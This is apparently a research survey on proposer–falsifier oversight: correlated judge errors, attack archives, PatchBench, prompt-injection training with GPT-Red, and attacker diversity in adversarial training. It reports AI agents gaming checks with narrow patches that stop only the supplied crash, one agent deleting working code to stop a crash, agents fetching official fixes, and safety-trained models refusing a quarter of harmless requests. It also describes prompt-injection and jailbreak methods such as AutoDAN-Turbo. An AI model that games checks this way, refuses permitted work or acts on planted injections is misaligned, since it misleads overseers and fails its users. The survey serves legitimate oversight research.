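Raw agreement between models is a poor measure of shared error, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, given the models' accuracy. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Model judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers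 accounted for accuracy. This bias is a problem if the adjudicator is a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

Newer measurements show how little an extra model can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes:

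```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2
```

At a correlation of 0.39, adding more models can never give you the equivalent of more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent models. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

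Models' errors can be even more correlated on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Even these figures can understate how often a whole group fails. Three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, could all be wrong on a quarter of questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Every model failed on 7.9% of programming problems.

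### Comparing the remedies

There is only weak evidence for the most obvious remedy, which is to use models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same claims, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined numerical estimates by 15 small models and found that errors within a family were not distinguishably more correlated than errors across families.

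The falsifier's accuracy usually matters more than its independence from the proposer. In the example where each model misses 20% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from about 10% to 8%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the falsifier misses only 10% of errors, joint misses fall to about 6%. So a stronger falsifier from the same family may be a better choice than a weaker one from another. Asking the same model again adds very little. In the study of numerical estimates, 30 answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones.

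Changing **what information the falsifier sees** helps with some errors. Code-A1's falsifier wrote better tests when it could read the program. Chauhan and colleagues' model answered from the specification alone and still made the planted mistake. Hiding the code stops a falsifier from copying errors in it but can't correct a misreading the falsifier already has.

The evidence for using **different tools** is stronger when the dispute is about what a program does. Running the code almost eliminated the false belief about rounding. It also showed that the OpenSSL flaw all ten of Agarwal's reviewers had confirmed did not exist. Project Zero's fuzzer and language model each found bugs that the other missed. These tools don't help when the models misunderstand what the program is supposed to do.

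**An outside adjudicator** was the only one of these remedies to correct a shared misreading of the task, and it worked only because the unaltered copy read "at most" correctly. A model from another family might misread the phrase. Chauhan and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong answers that fooled one model judge also fooled judges from other families. A trusted reference program, or a person who knows what the task means, is a safer choice.

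If you have neither, you can still catch some shared errors by giving both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues applied this check to models' direct answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. It exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. The check can't expose a model that accepts the false claim and consistently rejects the true one.

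You can measure how much a second falsifier adds for your own programs by planting errors, setting aside those the first falsifier catches, and measuring the second one's recall on the rest. In the opening example, that recall would be 80% in one case and 25% in the other, while testing each model separately would give 80% in both.

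## What the proposer gains by reusing discovered attacks

A falsifier may search for hours before it finds an input that breaks a program, but anyone can then run the program on that input in a fraction of a second. The same input can also test every later version of the program and any other program meant to do the same job. For example, the proposer can run each new version of `largest` on the list [0, 1].

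An attack archive lets the proposer benefit many times from one discovery. A useful entry holds more than the input:

```
input:      [0, 1]
expected:   1
failure:    version 1 returned 0
class:      lists whose last number is larger than all the others
```

The last line describes the attack class, which is the set of attacks that one correct fix would stop. It is the hardest line to write because the writer has to understand the bug.

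The simplest use of the archive is as a set of regression tests, which check that a change hasn't brought back an old error. The adjudicator runs every stored attack on a new output before the falsifier starts work. Ten thousand tests that take a hundredth of a second each finish in 100 seconds, and the falsifier can then spend all its effort looking for new errors.

The proposer's prompt can also include archived examples of how similar programs failed. This requires no training, but a prompt has limited room, and a misleading example can do harm.

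The third use is as training data. Training can teach the proposer to avoid an error without a reminder, but it takes more resources, and the trained proposer may still repeat the error, which a regression test built from the stored attack would always catch.

### How many counterexamples a proposer needs

Researchers in program synthesis were using archives like this before language models could write code. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, the proposer searches a set of candidate programs:

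1. The proposer picks a candidate that gives the right output on every stored counterexample.
2. The falsifier looks for an input on which the candidate fails. If there is none, the candidate is correct and the search ends.
3. Otherwise the input goes into the archive with its correct output, and the proposer picks again.

Every counterexample rules out at least the candidate it refuted. How many others it rules out depends on which candidate the proposer chose and which counterexample the falsifier chose.

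Suppose 1,024 candidates each decide whether an order qualifies for free delivery. Candidate 1 accepts orders of one or more items, candidate 2 accepts orders of two or more, and so on. The correct one is candidate 1,024. A proposer that picks any surviving candidate might start with candidate 1. The falsifier shows that an order of one item should not qualify, which rules out only candidate 1. An order of two items then rules out only candidate 2, and the search can continue this way for 1,023 counterexamples.

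A proposer that goes by majority needs at most 10. For each order size, it gives the answer that most surviving candidates give, so its first program accepts orders of 513 items or more. The falsifier has to reply with an order of 513 to 1,023 items, and any such order rules out at least 513 candidates.

The general argument is short. If the majority is wrong about an input, the counterexample rules out at least half of the survivors. After m counterexamples, at most N/2^m of the original N candidates are left. The correct one is always among them, so

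```
1 ≤ N / 2^m,   which means   m ≤ log₂ N
```

For 1,024 candidates, log₂ N is 10. The bound also holds for programs with many possible outputs, if the proposer gives the most common output and the falsifier's counterexample includes the correct output. The candidates that gave the correct output can't outnumber those that gave the most common one, so at most half survive. If the proposer learns only that its output was wrong, it can rule out only the candidates that shared that output, which may be few.

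Dana Angluin analysed this kind of game in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). A learner proposes a rule, and a teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample. Angluin showed that the learner can need far fewer counterexamples if it may propose a rule outside the set of candidates, such as the majority vote of those that remain. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate programs, and each accepts a different password. A learner that has to propose one of them may need 1,023 counterexamples, because each refutation can eliminate just one program. The majority vote rejects every password, so the only possible counterexample is the right password, which identifies the correct program.

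The speed of the search also depends on which counterexamples the falsifier chooses. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2017), Jha and Seshia relate this speed, for a finite set of candidates, to the set's teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs to single out any program in the set. The delivery rules have a teaching dimension of two, because the smallest order that qualifies and the largest that doesn't are enough to identify a rule. The same archive could therefore need two entries or 1,023, depending on the falsifier's choices. A falsifier that is rewarded for any refutation has no reason to look for the most informative one.

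These results assume a finite, fixed set of candidates that contains a correct program. They also assume that every counterexample is valid and that the falsifier finds one whenever one exists. A single invalid test can permanently eliminate the correct program, so the adjudicator should check a test's expected output before the test enters the archive. If the set contains no correct program, the search eventually eliminates every candidate.

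A language model doesn't choose its programs from a fixed set. After retraining, or with a different prompt, it may repeat an error it had stopped making. Voting is also impractical for all but very short programs. There are at most 2^8192 programs that fill exactly one kilobyte, so 8,192 counterexamples would be enough in principle, but no computer could run 2^8192 programs to count their votes. A proposer can sample a few dozen programs and take a vote among them, but then the bound no longer applies. The bound also limits only the number of counterexamples, not the time it takes to find them.

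### Why old opponents have to stay

An archive can also hold old versions of the players. In the earlier example of a bug hidden in part A or part B of a program, the proposer kept switching parts and the falsifier kept following it. If the falsifier trains only against the latest proposer, it can forget how to check part A while the bug is in part B, and its win rate against that proposer may not reveal the loss.

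The same problem arises in competitive evolution, where two populations of programs evolve by playing each other. An ability that no current opponent tests gives no advantage, so it can disappear. As a remedy, Rosin and Belew proposed keeping a "hall of fame" of good players from past generations in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997). New players faced a sample of these as well as current opponents. They tested the method on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

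Sampling saved opponents takes less compute than playing all of them, but some may go unused for many rounds. With 100 saved opponents and 10 random picks per round, any given one has a 12% chance of not being picked for 20 rounds in a row. Stored test inputs usually take little enough compute to run them all, so there is less reason to sample them.

In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what an archive adds to safety training. In their method, Safety Self-Play, one model plays both proposer and falsifier, as in Self-RedTeam. The falsifier disguises a harmful goal, and a model judge scores the proposer's response from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). The falsifier's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the proposer's is (5 − score)/4, so the two add up to 1.

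The archive helps both roles. If the proposer's reward is below 0.5, the system stores the falsifier's request so that the proposer can try it again. If the falsifier's reward is below 0.5, it stores the harmful goal so that the falsifier can try a different disguise. It then replays the entries with the highest priority:

```
priority = (1 − latest reward) + √2 · √( ln N / (n + 1) )
```

N is the number of entries and n is how often the system has replayed this one. With 80 entries, roughly the size at which the archive settled, the second term is 2.96 for an entry never replayed and 0.94 after nine replays. The first term is between 0.5 and 1 for any entry that belongs in the archive. The system therefore mostly rotates through the entries, with some preference for the worst failures.

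The table shows the average success rate of six kinds of attack on each model, calculated from the paper's results:

| Model | Untrained | Self-play without replay | Replay in random order | Replay by priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral3-8B | 74.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

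Removing replay raised the attack success rate in all 24 combinations of model and attack. Self-play accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, but replay more than halved the number that still succeeded against Qwen and Llama. On every model except Mistral, most of replay's benefit came from choosing which failures to replay.

Wang and colleagues don't give refusal rates for these comparisons, so some of the gain could come from refusing more often. The training reward doesn't discourage refusals, because every request starts from a harmful goal. The fully trained models refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, though the other defences in that comparison refused more. The paper also gives two figures for one of the 24 combinations, 5.1% in the main results and 10.1% in the comparison of replay methods.

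Without the archive, the two roles' rewards swung back and forth around 0.5, which the researchers attribute to a cycle of overfitting and forgetting. With the archive, both rewards tended to rise. The rise must come from replayed problems, which each role was gradually learning to solve, because the two rewards in a game add up to 1 and so both roles can't have been winning more of their new games.

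The system deletes an entry once the model handles it well. This saves training time, but the entry can then no longer be used to check whether the model has forgotten how to handle the attack. A safer design would stop training on a solved attack but keep it as a regression test.

### Fixing the class or only the example

Stored attacks are worth much less if the proposer learns to stop only those exact attacks. Here is a bad repair of the faulty `largest` function:

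```
largest(a):
    if n = 2: return the larger of a[1] and a[2]    # added to stop [0, 1]
    ...                                             # the faulty loop is unchanged
```

This version passes the stored test and handles every other list of two numbers correctly, but it returns 2 for [1, 2, 3]. Ten random lists of three different numbers would expose the error 98% of the time, so the archive should store a way to generate variants along with the original input.

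In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for security bugs in C and C++. They gave AI agents 213 tasks from 32 projects. In each task, the agent received the code, a crashing input and a crash report, and had to repair the bug. The researchers then automatically altered the crashing input and kept the variants that crashed the faulty program but not a correctly repaired one. They also ran the project's own tests and checked that the agent's version gave the same output as the correct repair on harmless inputs.

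| Agent | Stops the supplied input | Also stops the variants | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

For the top three agents, between 16% and 23% of the repairs that stopped the supplied input failed on a variant. Many other repairs stopped every crash in the set but changed how the program handled valid inputs. One agent prevented a crash by deleting the block of code that extracted connection metadata. The four agents did about equally well on the supplied input, although the weakest solved far fewer tasks. Increasing the budget from $5 to $25 per task raised Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

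The most common failure was a check added close to the crash. A bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows why that doesn't work. The compiler should pack a call's arguments into an array when there are 15 or more, but in one case it used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. The interpreter then read the first argument as if it were the array and crashed. The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead went to where the crash occurred and added a check that the first argument was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation on arrays still crashed. If the first argument happened to be an array, the program continued with the wrong data.

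Shen and colleagues deliberately chose bugs whose cause was away from the crash, so agents should do better on ordinary bugs. But when the researchers reviewed the Codex repairs that had passed every check, they found that 7.1% still left part of the cause in place.

Researchers at Northwestern University found a similar gap when they tested three generations of Claude models on 112 security bugs, using the tests that maintainers had written for their own fixes (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*). The newest stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. For one PHP bug, one repair corrected the logic, while another raised an error for any unusual input and so broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both passed PHP's existing tests. Some failures were not the model's fault. For example, one correct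 repair failed because the test it added clashed with the maintainers' test file.

### The dispute over 1Password's figures

The lowest success rates come from a study at 1Password, which makes a password manager. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026. They chose bugs whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. The models made 6,480 attempts, and the researchers excluded 400 in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

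1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the remaining 6,080:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and did no harm | 26.0% |
| Fixed it without adding a vulnerability, but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it unfixed, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

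More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous code instead of removing it. In Spring AI, a Java framework, user input could reach an evaluator that would run it as code. Both models often patched this by neutralising selected characters in the input. A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one, which stops the whole class of attacks.

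In the study, 31% of patches were clean when the prompt included correct information about the bug, compared with 15% when it included wrong information about the bug's cause or how to fix it. Giving a proposer an archive entry with a wrong diagnosis could therefore be worse than giving it no entry.

The security firm Trail of Bits objected that the study misrepresents AI patching. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the firm argued that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the models used only their default reasoning settings. In the firm's own count, which excluded patches that seemed to use the official fix, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself calls this figure far too generous as a measure of successful repair, because a patch can block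 one exploit and leave the vulnerability in place.

The grading is a more serious weakness. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them, and their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that cites the paper's later sections. For one Linux vulnerability, the official fix the graders used contained an off-by-one error, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. The same error appeared in 248 of the AI patches, and the graders caught 24 of them. flyingpenguin also quotes a success rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, while 1Password gives 31%. Both give a rate of about 15% with wrong guidance.

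Both sides have a stake in the result. 1Password launched a research team with this study, and Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a patching programme. The 26% and 86% figures also measure different things, so one doesn't refute the other. The 26% probably understates what well-equipped agents can do, and the 86% counts fixes that cover only the example. PatchBench is better evidence on this point because its results come from running the variants rather than from a model's judgement.

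Agents are also getting better at patching. On one set of 63 vulnerabilities, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports 33 correct patches from a 2025 agent and about 45 from the best agents of early 2026. Trail of Bits (2026) has released tools meant to make an agent fix a bug's variants along with the reported case, and it advises projects to write down what a regression test has to show.

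### Separating practice from testing

A proposer can also pass a test by recalling or looking up the fix. On an older set of public bugs, Shen and colleagues found that 25% of agents' patches were nearly the same as the developers' own. The share fell almost to zero when the researchers moved old bugs into newer versions of the code and rewrote the surrounding lines. In the Northwestern study, one agent with web access fetched the official fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history and reproduced a related fix almost line for line. The researchers considered this reasonable, since a human developer would do the same.

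An archive helps a proposer doing real work partly by letting it reuse old fixes, but that reuse spoils a test of how well the proposer handles new attacks. Part of the archive should therefore stay out of the proposer's prompts and training data. Holding back whole attack classes is better than holding back individual attacks, because a proposer that has trained on [0, 1] has already seen the flaw that [5, 9] exposes.

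### Attackers keep archives too

A falsifier can also reuse discoveries. An attack that no longer works on one program may still work on another, or on a copy that nobody has updated. A known attack is also a good starting point for finding others. In PatchBench, ten minutes of searching from the known crashing input produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug, while ten minutes of a broader search added a median of four. The researchers used these variants to test repairs, but an attacker could use the same method to get around a narrow repair.

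AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack on language models' safety training, keeps a library of strategies that have worked and draws on it for new requests. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it succeeded more often than PAIR, which has no such library, on all six target models. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% for PAIR. The two methods differ in other ways, so the library may account for only part of the gap.

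## How fast new attacks appear, and when reuse keeps up

An archive protects the proposer only against attacks that somebody has already found. A proposer that learns from every counterexample may need only a few, but the falsifier still has to find them, and outside attackers may be searching too. Whether the proposer keeps up depends on how many attack classes remain undiscovered and how quickly they are found.

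### The chance that the next attack is new

In the best case, the proposer permanently fixes the whole attack class whenever the falsifier finds an attack. Then only attacks from classes nobody has seen can succeed, and the proposer's exposure is the probability that the next attack comes from one of those classes.

Let p be the share of attacks that belong to a particular class. The chance that n attacks have all missed this class is (1 − p)^n, and the next attack belongs to it with probability p. Adding this up over all classes gives

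```
exposure after n attacks = sum over all classes of p · (1 − p)^n
```

With 100 equally common classes, each p is 0.01, and the exposure after 500 attacks is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If there are instead 10,000 classes and their frequency falls as 1/rank, the second class is half as common as the first and the third is one-third as common. The most common class makes up about 10% of attacks, and the rarest about one in 98,000.

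| Attacks so far | Exposure with 100 equally common classes | Exposure with 10,000 classes, frequency falling as 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 71% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 48% |
| 5,000 | Practically 0 | 25% |
| 50,000 | Practically 0 | 6% |

After 50 attacks, the two cases look much the same. After 5,000, the proposer in the first case has almost certainly fixed everything, while in the second the falsifier has found only about 1,750 of the 10,000 classes. Those 1,750 account for three quarters of all attacks, and the rest come from thousands of classes that are each rare.

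After n attacks, classes with a frequency of about 1/n add most to the exposure. More common classes have probably appeared already, and much rarer ones seldom appear. A single class can add at most 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718, so S classes can add at most S/(e·n). For 100 classes and 500 attacks, this limit is about 7%, whatever the class frequencies are. For 10,000 classes, the limit is above 100%, and therefore uninformative, until the falsifier has made about 3,700 attacks.

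This all assumes that each fix stops its whole class of attacks. If a fifth of fixes stopped only the reported example, roughly as Shen and colleagues found with AI agents, and nobody revisited them, about 20% of attacks would still succeed after 500 attacks on the 100 equal classes. Nearly all of those successes would come from the incomplete fixes, since only 0.7% of attacks would come from unseen classes.

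### Estimating the exposure from classes seen once

In practice nobody knows the frequencies, or even how many classes there are. The Good-Turing estimate gets around this by counting the classes that have come up exactly once:

```
estimated exposure = classes seen exactly once / attacks so far
```

This works because an attack removed from the record would be new to an archive built from the others if its class appears nowhere else in the record. The share of attacks with a class of their own therefore estimates how often an attack is new to an archive of almost this size. If 500 attacks include 240 classes seen once, the estimate is 48%, which is the average result for the 1/rank example. In the example with 100 equal classes, only about three classes would be seen once, for an estimate of 0.6%.

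Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. Böhme applied it to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018). Dividing 1 by the estimate gives the expected number of further attacks needed to find the next new class, which is about two at 48% and about 150 at 0.7%.

In fuzzing, the estimate is usually based on counting the parts of the program that tests reach. One test can reach many parts at once, which can make the estimate far too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the 100th test enters a long, rarely used branch. The number of parts seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability becomes an impossible 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached something no other test reached. Three of the 100 tests did, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the median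 error of this version was a fifth of the original's. A falsifier whose attacks each report several errors should use this version too.

The estimate also depends on what you count as one class. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing to the situations a deployed machine-learning system meets, calls defining these classes a key step. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes an automated search for attacks on an AI agent. Making the search five times larger produced more successful attacks but no new types. Across all settings, the number of successful attacks rose from 10 to 54, while the number of types stopped at four. The estimated exposure would be 100% if you treated the 54 attacks as 54 classes, each seen once, but 0% if you treated them as four classes, each seen several times. The right grouping depends on the fixes, so the 54 attacks count as four classes only if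 four correct fixes would stop them all.

A more basic problem is that the method assumes the next attack comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which isn't true when the falsifier learns. The probability that a greybox fuzzer finds a particular error, for example, rises as the fuzzer learns. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes estimators that allow for it. But you can't predict from past attacks what a much better falsifier would find next year.

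### What each new discovery costs

The number of classes the falsifier can expect to have found after n attacks is

```
classes found after n attacks = sum over all classes of [ 1 − (1 − p)^n ]
```

Each additional attack raises this sum by exactly the exposure. So if the proposer's exposure is falling, the falsifier's discoveries are slowing down.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much bug discovery slows down, using two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. In one set of programs, 512 machines would cut the time to reach the same number of crashes from almost six hours to under a minute. But each doubling of the machines added only roughly the same number of new bugs, so the number of machines needed for each further discovery grew exponentially.

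They estimated the results for hundreds of machines by rescaling the times from ordinary runs. This assumes that machines can share their findings with no overhead, so real runs would need more computing resources. The direct evidence on vulnerabilities is also thin, since it comes from 25 programs with one known vulnerability each. But the same pattern appeared in most of their measurements of how much code the fuzzers reached, which involve far more data.

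Their explanation is that a few classes are very common and a great many are extremely rare. In their simulations, class frequencies vary so widely that each doubling of effort finds a similar number of new classes. The pattern disappears if all classes are equally common or if only one is left.

Even if every doubling of the number of attacks reveals five new classes, the exposure is only about 0.14% after 5,000 attacks and 0.014% after 50,000. An attacker with a small budget will probably find no new classes, but one who can run as many attacks as the falsifier already has will find about five, however large that number is.

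The exponential growth in effort applies to running the same fuzzer for longer. Security researchers who responded to Böhme and Falk pointed out that a better fuzzer, such as one that uses the grammar of its inputs, can find a bug with orders of magnitude less effort. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* similarly suggests that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year. The underlying model may not hold, but the reasoning is plausible because a class that is rare for one fuzzer can be common for another.

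Nobody seems to have established which curve describes the errors of language models. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that the number of distinct failure types in one application grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures observed, which would match the fuzzing results. It acknowledges that this is untested, because researchers have only the final counts of failure types from their studies and no record of how those counts grew.

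Language models that search for bugs may still be finding new ones almost as fast as when they started. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), Claude Code searched several applications for vulnerabilities, and on average its valid findings grew roughly linearly throughout each run. A constant rate of discovery means the exposure has hardly begun to fall. On one application, though, valid findings levelled off late in a run while false alarms accumulated. A falsifier's total output can therefore keep growing after it has stopped finding real problems.

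### GPT-Red

The largest published test of the contest between a proposer and a falsifier is OpenAI's GPT-Red, a falsifier that attacks other language models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, July 2026). They started from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

Most of its attacks are prompt injections. These are instructions planted in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. GPT-Red is the falsifier here, and the agents it attacks take the place of the proposer. One round of training works like this:

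1. The system picks a task, a model to attack, a goal for the attack and the place where GPT-Red may insert text.
2. GPT-Red writes drafts, tries them on the model, sees how it responds and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The system inserts the attack, and the model carries on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack achieves its goal. The other model earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
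6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In smaller, controlled runs by Wallace and colleagues, the falsifier's success rate rose when it found a strategy that worked, dipped when the model under attack learned to resist it, and recovered when the falsifier found another. Simple strategies appeared early and more complex ones later. The model under attack could learn to resist each strategy, but the falsifier kept finding new ones during the runs.

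When the researchers tested versions from different stages of training against each other, later falsifiers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the opponent, old or new. The falsifier was therefore improving overall rather than just cycling through strategies, since forgetting old strategies should have made it worse against early versions of the opponent. Training against a falsifier that kept learning also made the opponent more robust than training against a fixed one did.

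Old attacks worked less often on newer models. When the researchers replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks against earlier OpenAI models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often as they did on newer ones. The newer models in the comparison were still vulnerable to more than half as many attacks as the older ones.

The researchers then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and tested it on material they had kept out of its training:

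| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, after training on the weakest half; unseen sets of tasks; all coding tasks | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the same competition | None succeeded, after the researchers corrected one grading error |

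The first row is the best evidence that fixes carry over to attacks the model hasn't seen, because whole areas of work were missing from its training. It also shows how much can remain, since close to half of the attacks still succeeded in the hardest of these tests. (The researchers had deliberately chosen strong ones.)

The 4% figure comes from testing GPT-5.6 against the falsifier whose attacks it was trained on, and a fresh falsifier trained against GPT-5.6 itself might do better. At 4% per attempt, an attacker would still have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 independent attempts. However, the test left out the extra safeguards around a deployed model, so real attackers would find it harder.

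GPT-Red also found more working attacks than human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) when both worked on the same competition scenarios. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make it better than people in general, because humans may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red never considered. The test compares how well each side searches for attacks within a given set of scenarios, but it can't measure how many classes of attack lie outside that set.

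GPT-Red tests how a model behaves under attack, not whether a claim is true or a program is correct. The structure of its training should still apply to claims and code, which means checking that an attack is valid before rewarding it, letting the falsifier try out drafts, and keeping both sides learning. The dips and recoveries may well appear there too, since *RLAC*'s proposer also learned to avoid its falsifier's usual tests when the falsifier stopped learning.

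The success rates don't carry over from models to programs. Reuse should work better for a finished program than for a model's behaviour, because a program can have a precise specification, and a correct fix stays correct until someone changes the code. A model can receive almost any text, and a fix to its behaviour is a change in probabilities that the next round of training may undo. The comparison is harder for factual claims, because each new text contains new claims that can be wrong.

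### When the falsifier stops inventing

A falling success rate can also mean that the falsifier has become repetitive. Rewarding success encourages repetition. Suppose a falsifier uses two strategies equally often, and one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 40%. If each update multiplies the use of a strategy by its success rate, the use of the better strategy relative to the other grows by a factor of 1.25 per update. After ten updates, the falsifier uses the better strategy nine times as often, and after twenty, 87 times as often, even though the weaker strategy is still useful for finding faults.

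Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem at Microsoft. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, they trained falsifiers with AdvGRPO, which uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to score each attack relative to others written for the same goal. Their best falsifiers succeeded against GPT-4.1 about 90% of the time, but the attacks converged on a narrow set of approaches as training went on.

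The researchers tried two remedies that encourage varied wording. One helped slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the wording varied but left the dominant strategy unchanged. They conclude that the reward probably has to favour new *strategies*, but they didn't test such a reward.

The narrow attacks may have left gaps in the other model's defences. The table shows how often attacks from two public collections succeeded against models that started out identical:

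| Training | HarmBench | DAN, a collection of older jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 39.3% |
| AdvGRPO with the larger falsifier | 4.7% | 24.0% |
| AdvGame, a rival method | 4.7% | 10.3% |

The two methods did equally well on HarmBench, but the AdvGRPO model was much weaker on DAN, whose attacks were unlike those it had trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest the loss of variety as a possible reason. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show whether the loss of variety was the cause.

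A falsifier can also be too weak to invent new attacks. When both models started untrained, the model under attack soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new strategies. Training the falsifier on its own first gave better results on average, though results without this step varied a lot between runs.

Two papers from November 2026 looked at the loss of variety more closely. In the first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter falsifier against a smaller model in three separate runs. Tava measured variety as the difference in meaning between attacks on the same goal, calculated from a language model's numerical representation of each text. After 24 updates, the three falsifiers kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original variety, and their success rates against the untrained opponent had risen by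 58 to 81 percentage points.

Variety rose at first in two of the runs, in one case to 166% of the starting level, so someone running a shorter test could have concluded that training makes a falsifier more inventive. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the reported intervals less reliable, but the three endpoints are so similar that they are hard to dismiss.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava investigated why a falsifier's attacks become less varied during training. After 12 updates, a falsifier facing a frozen opponent kept 50% of its variety, while one facing an opponent that was also learning kept 89%. A learning opponent therefore delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. Halving the size of the updates made little difference. The most likely cause was the reward, which counted only success. Successful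 attacks were less varied than attacks in general, and training made the falsifier write more attacks like them.

Attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled an earlier failure, even just after the opponent had trained on successful attacks. That training evidently didn't fully protect it against similar attacks. Each update used at most 64 successful attacks, so heavier training might have worked better.

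This second paper uses the same author's set-up and reanalyses the three earlier runs, so it isn't an independent replication. It adds only one new run for each condition. Both papers use small models.

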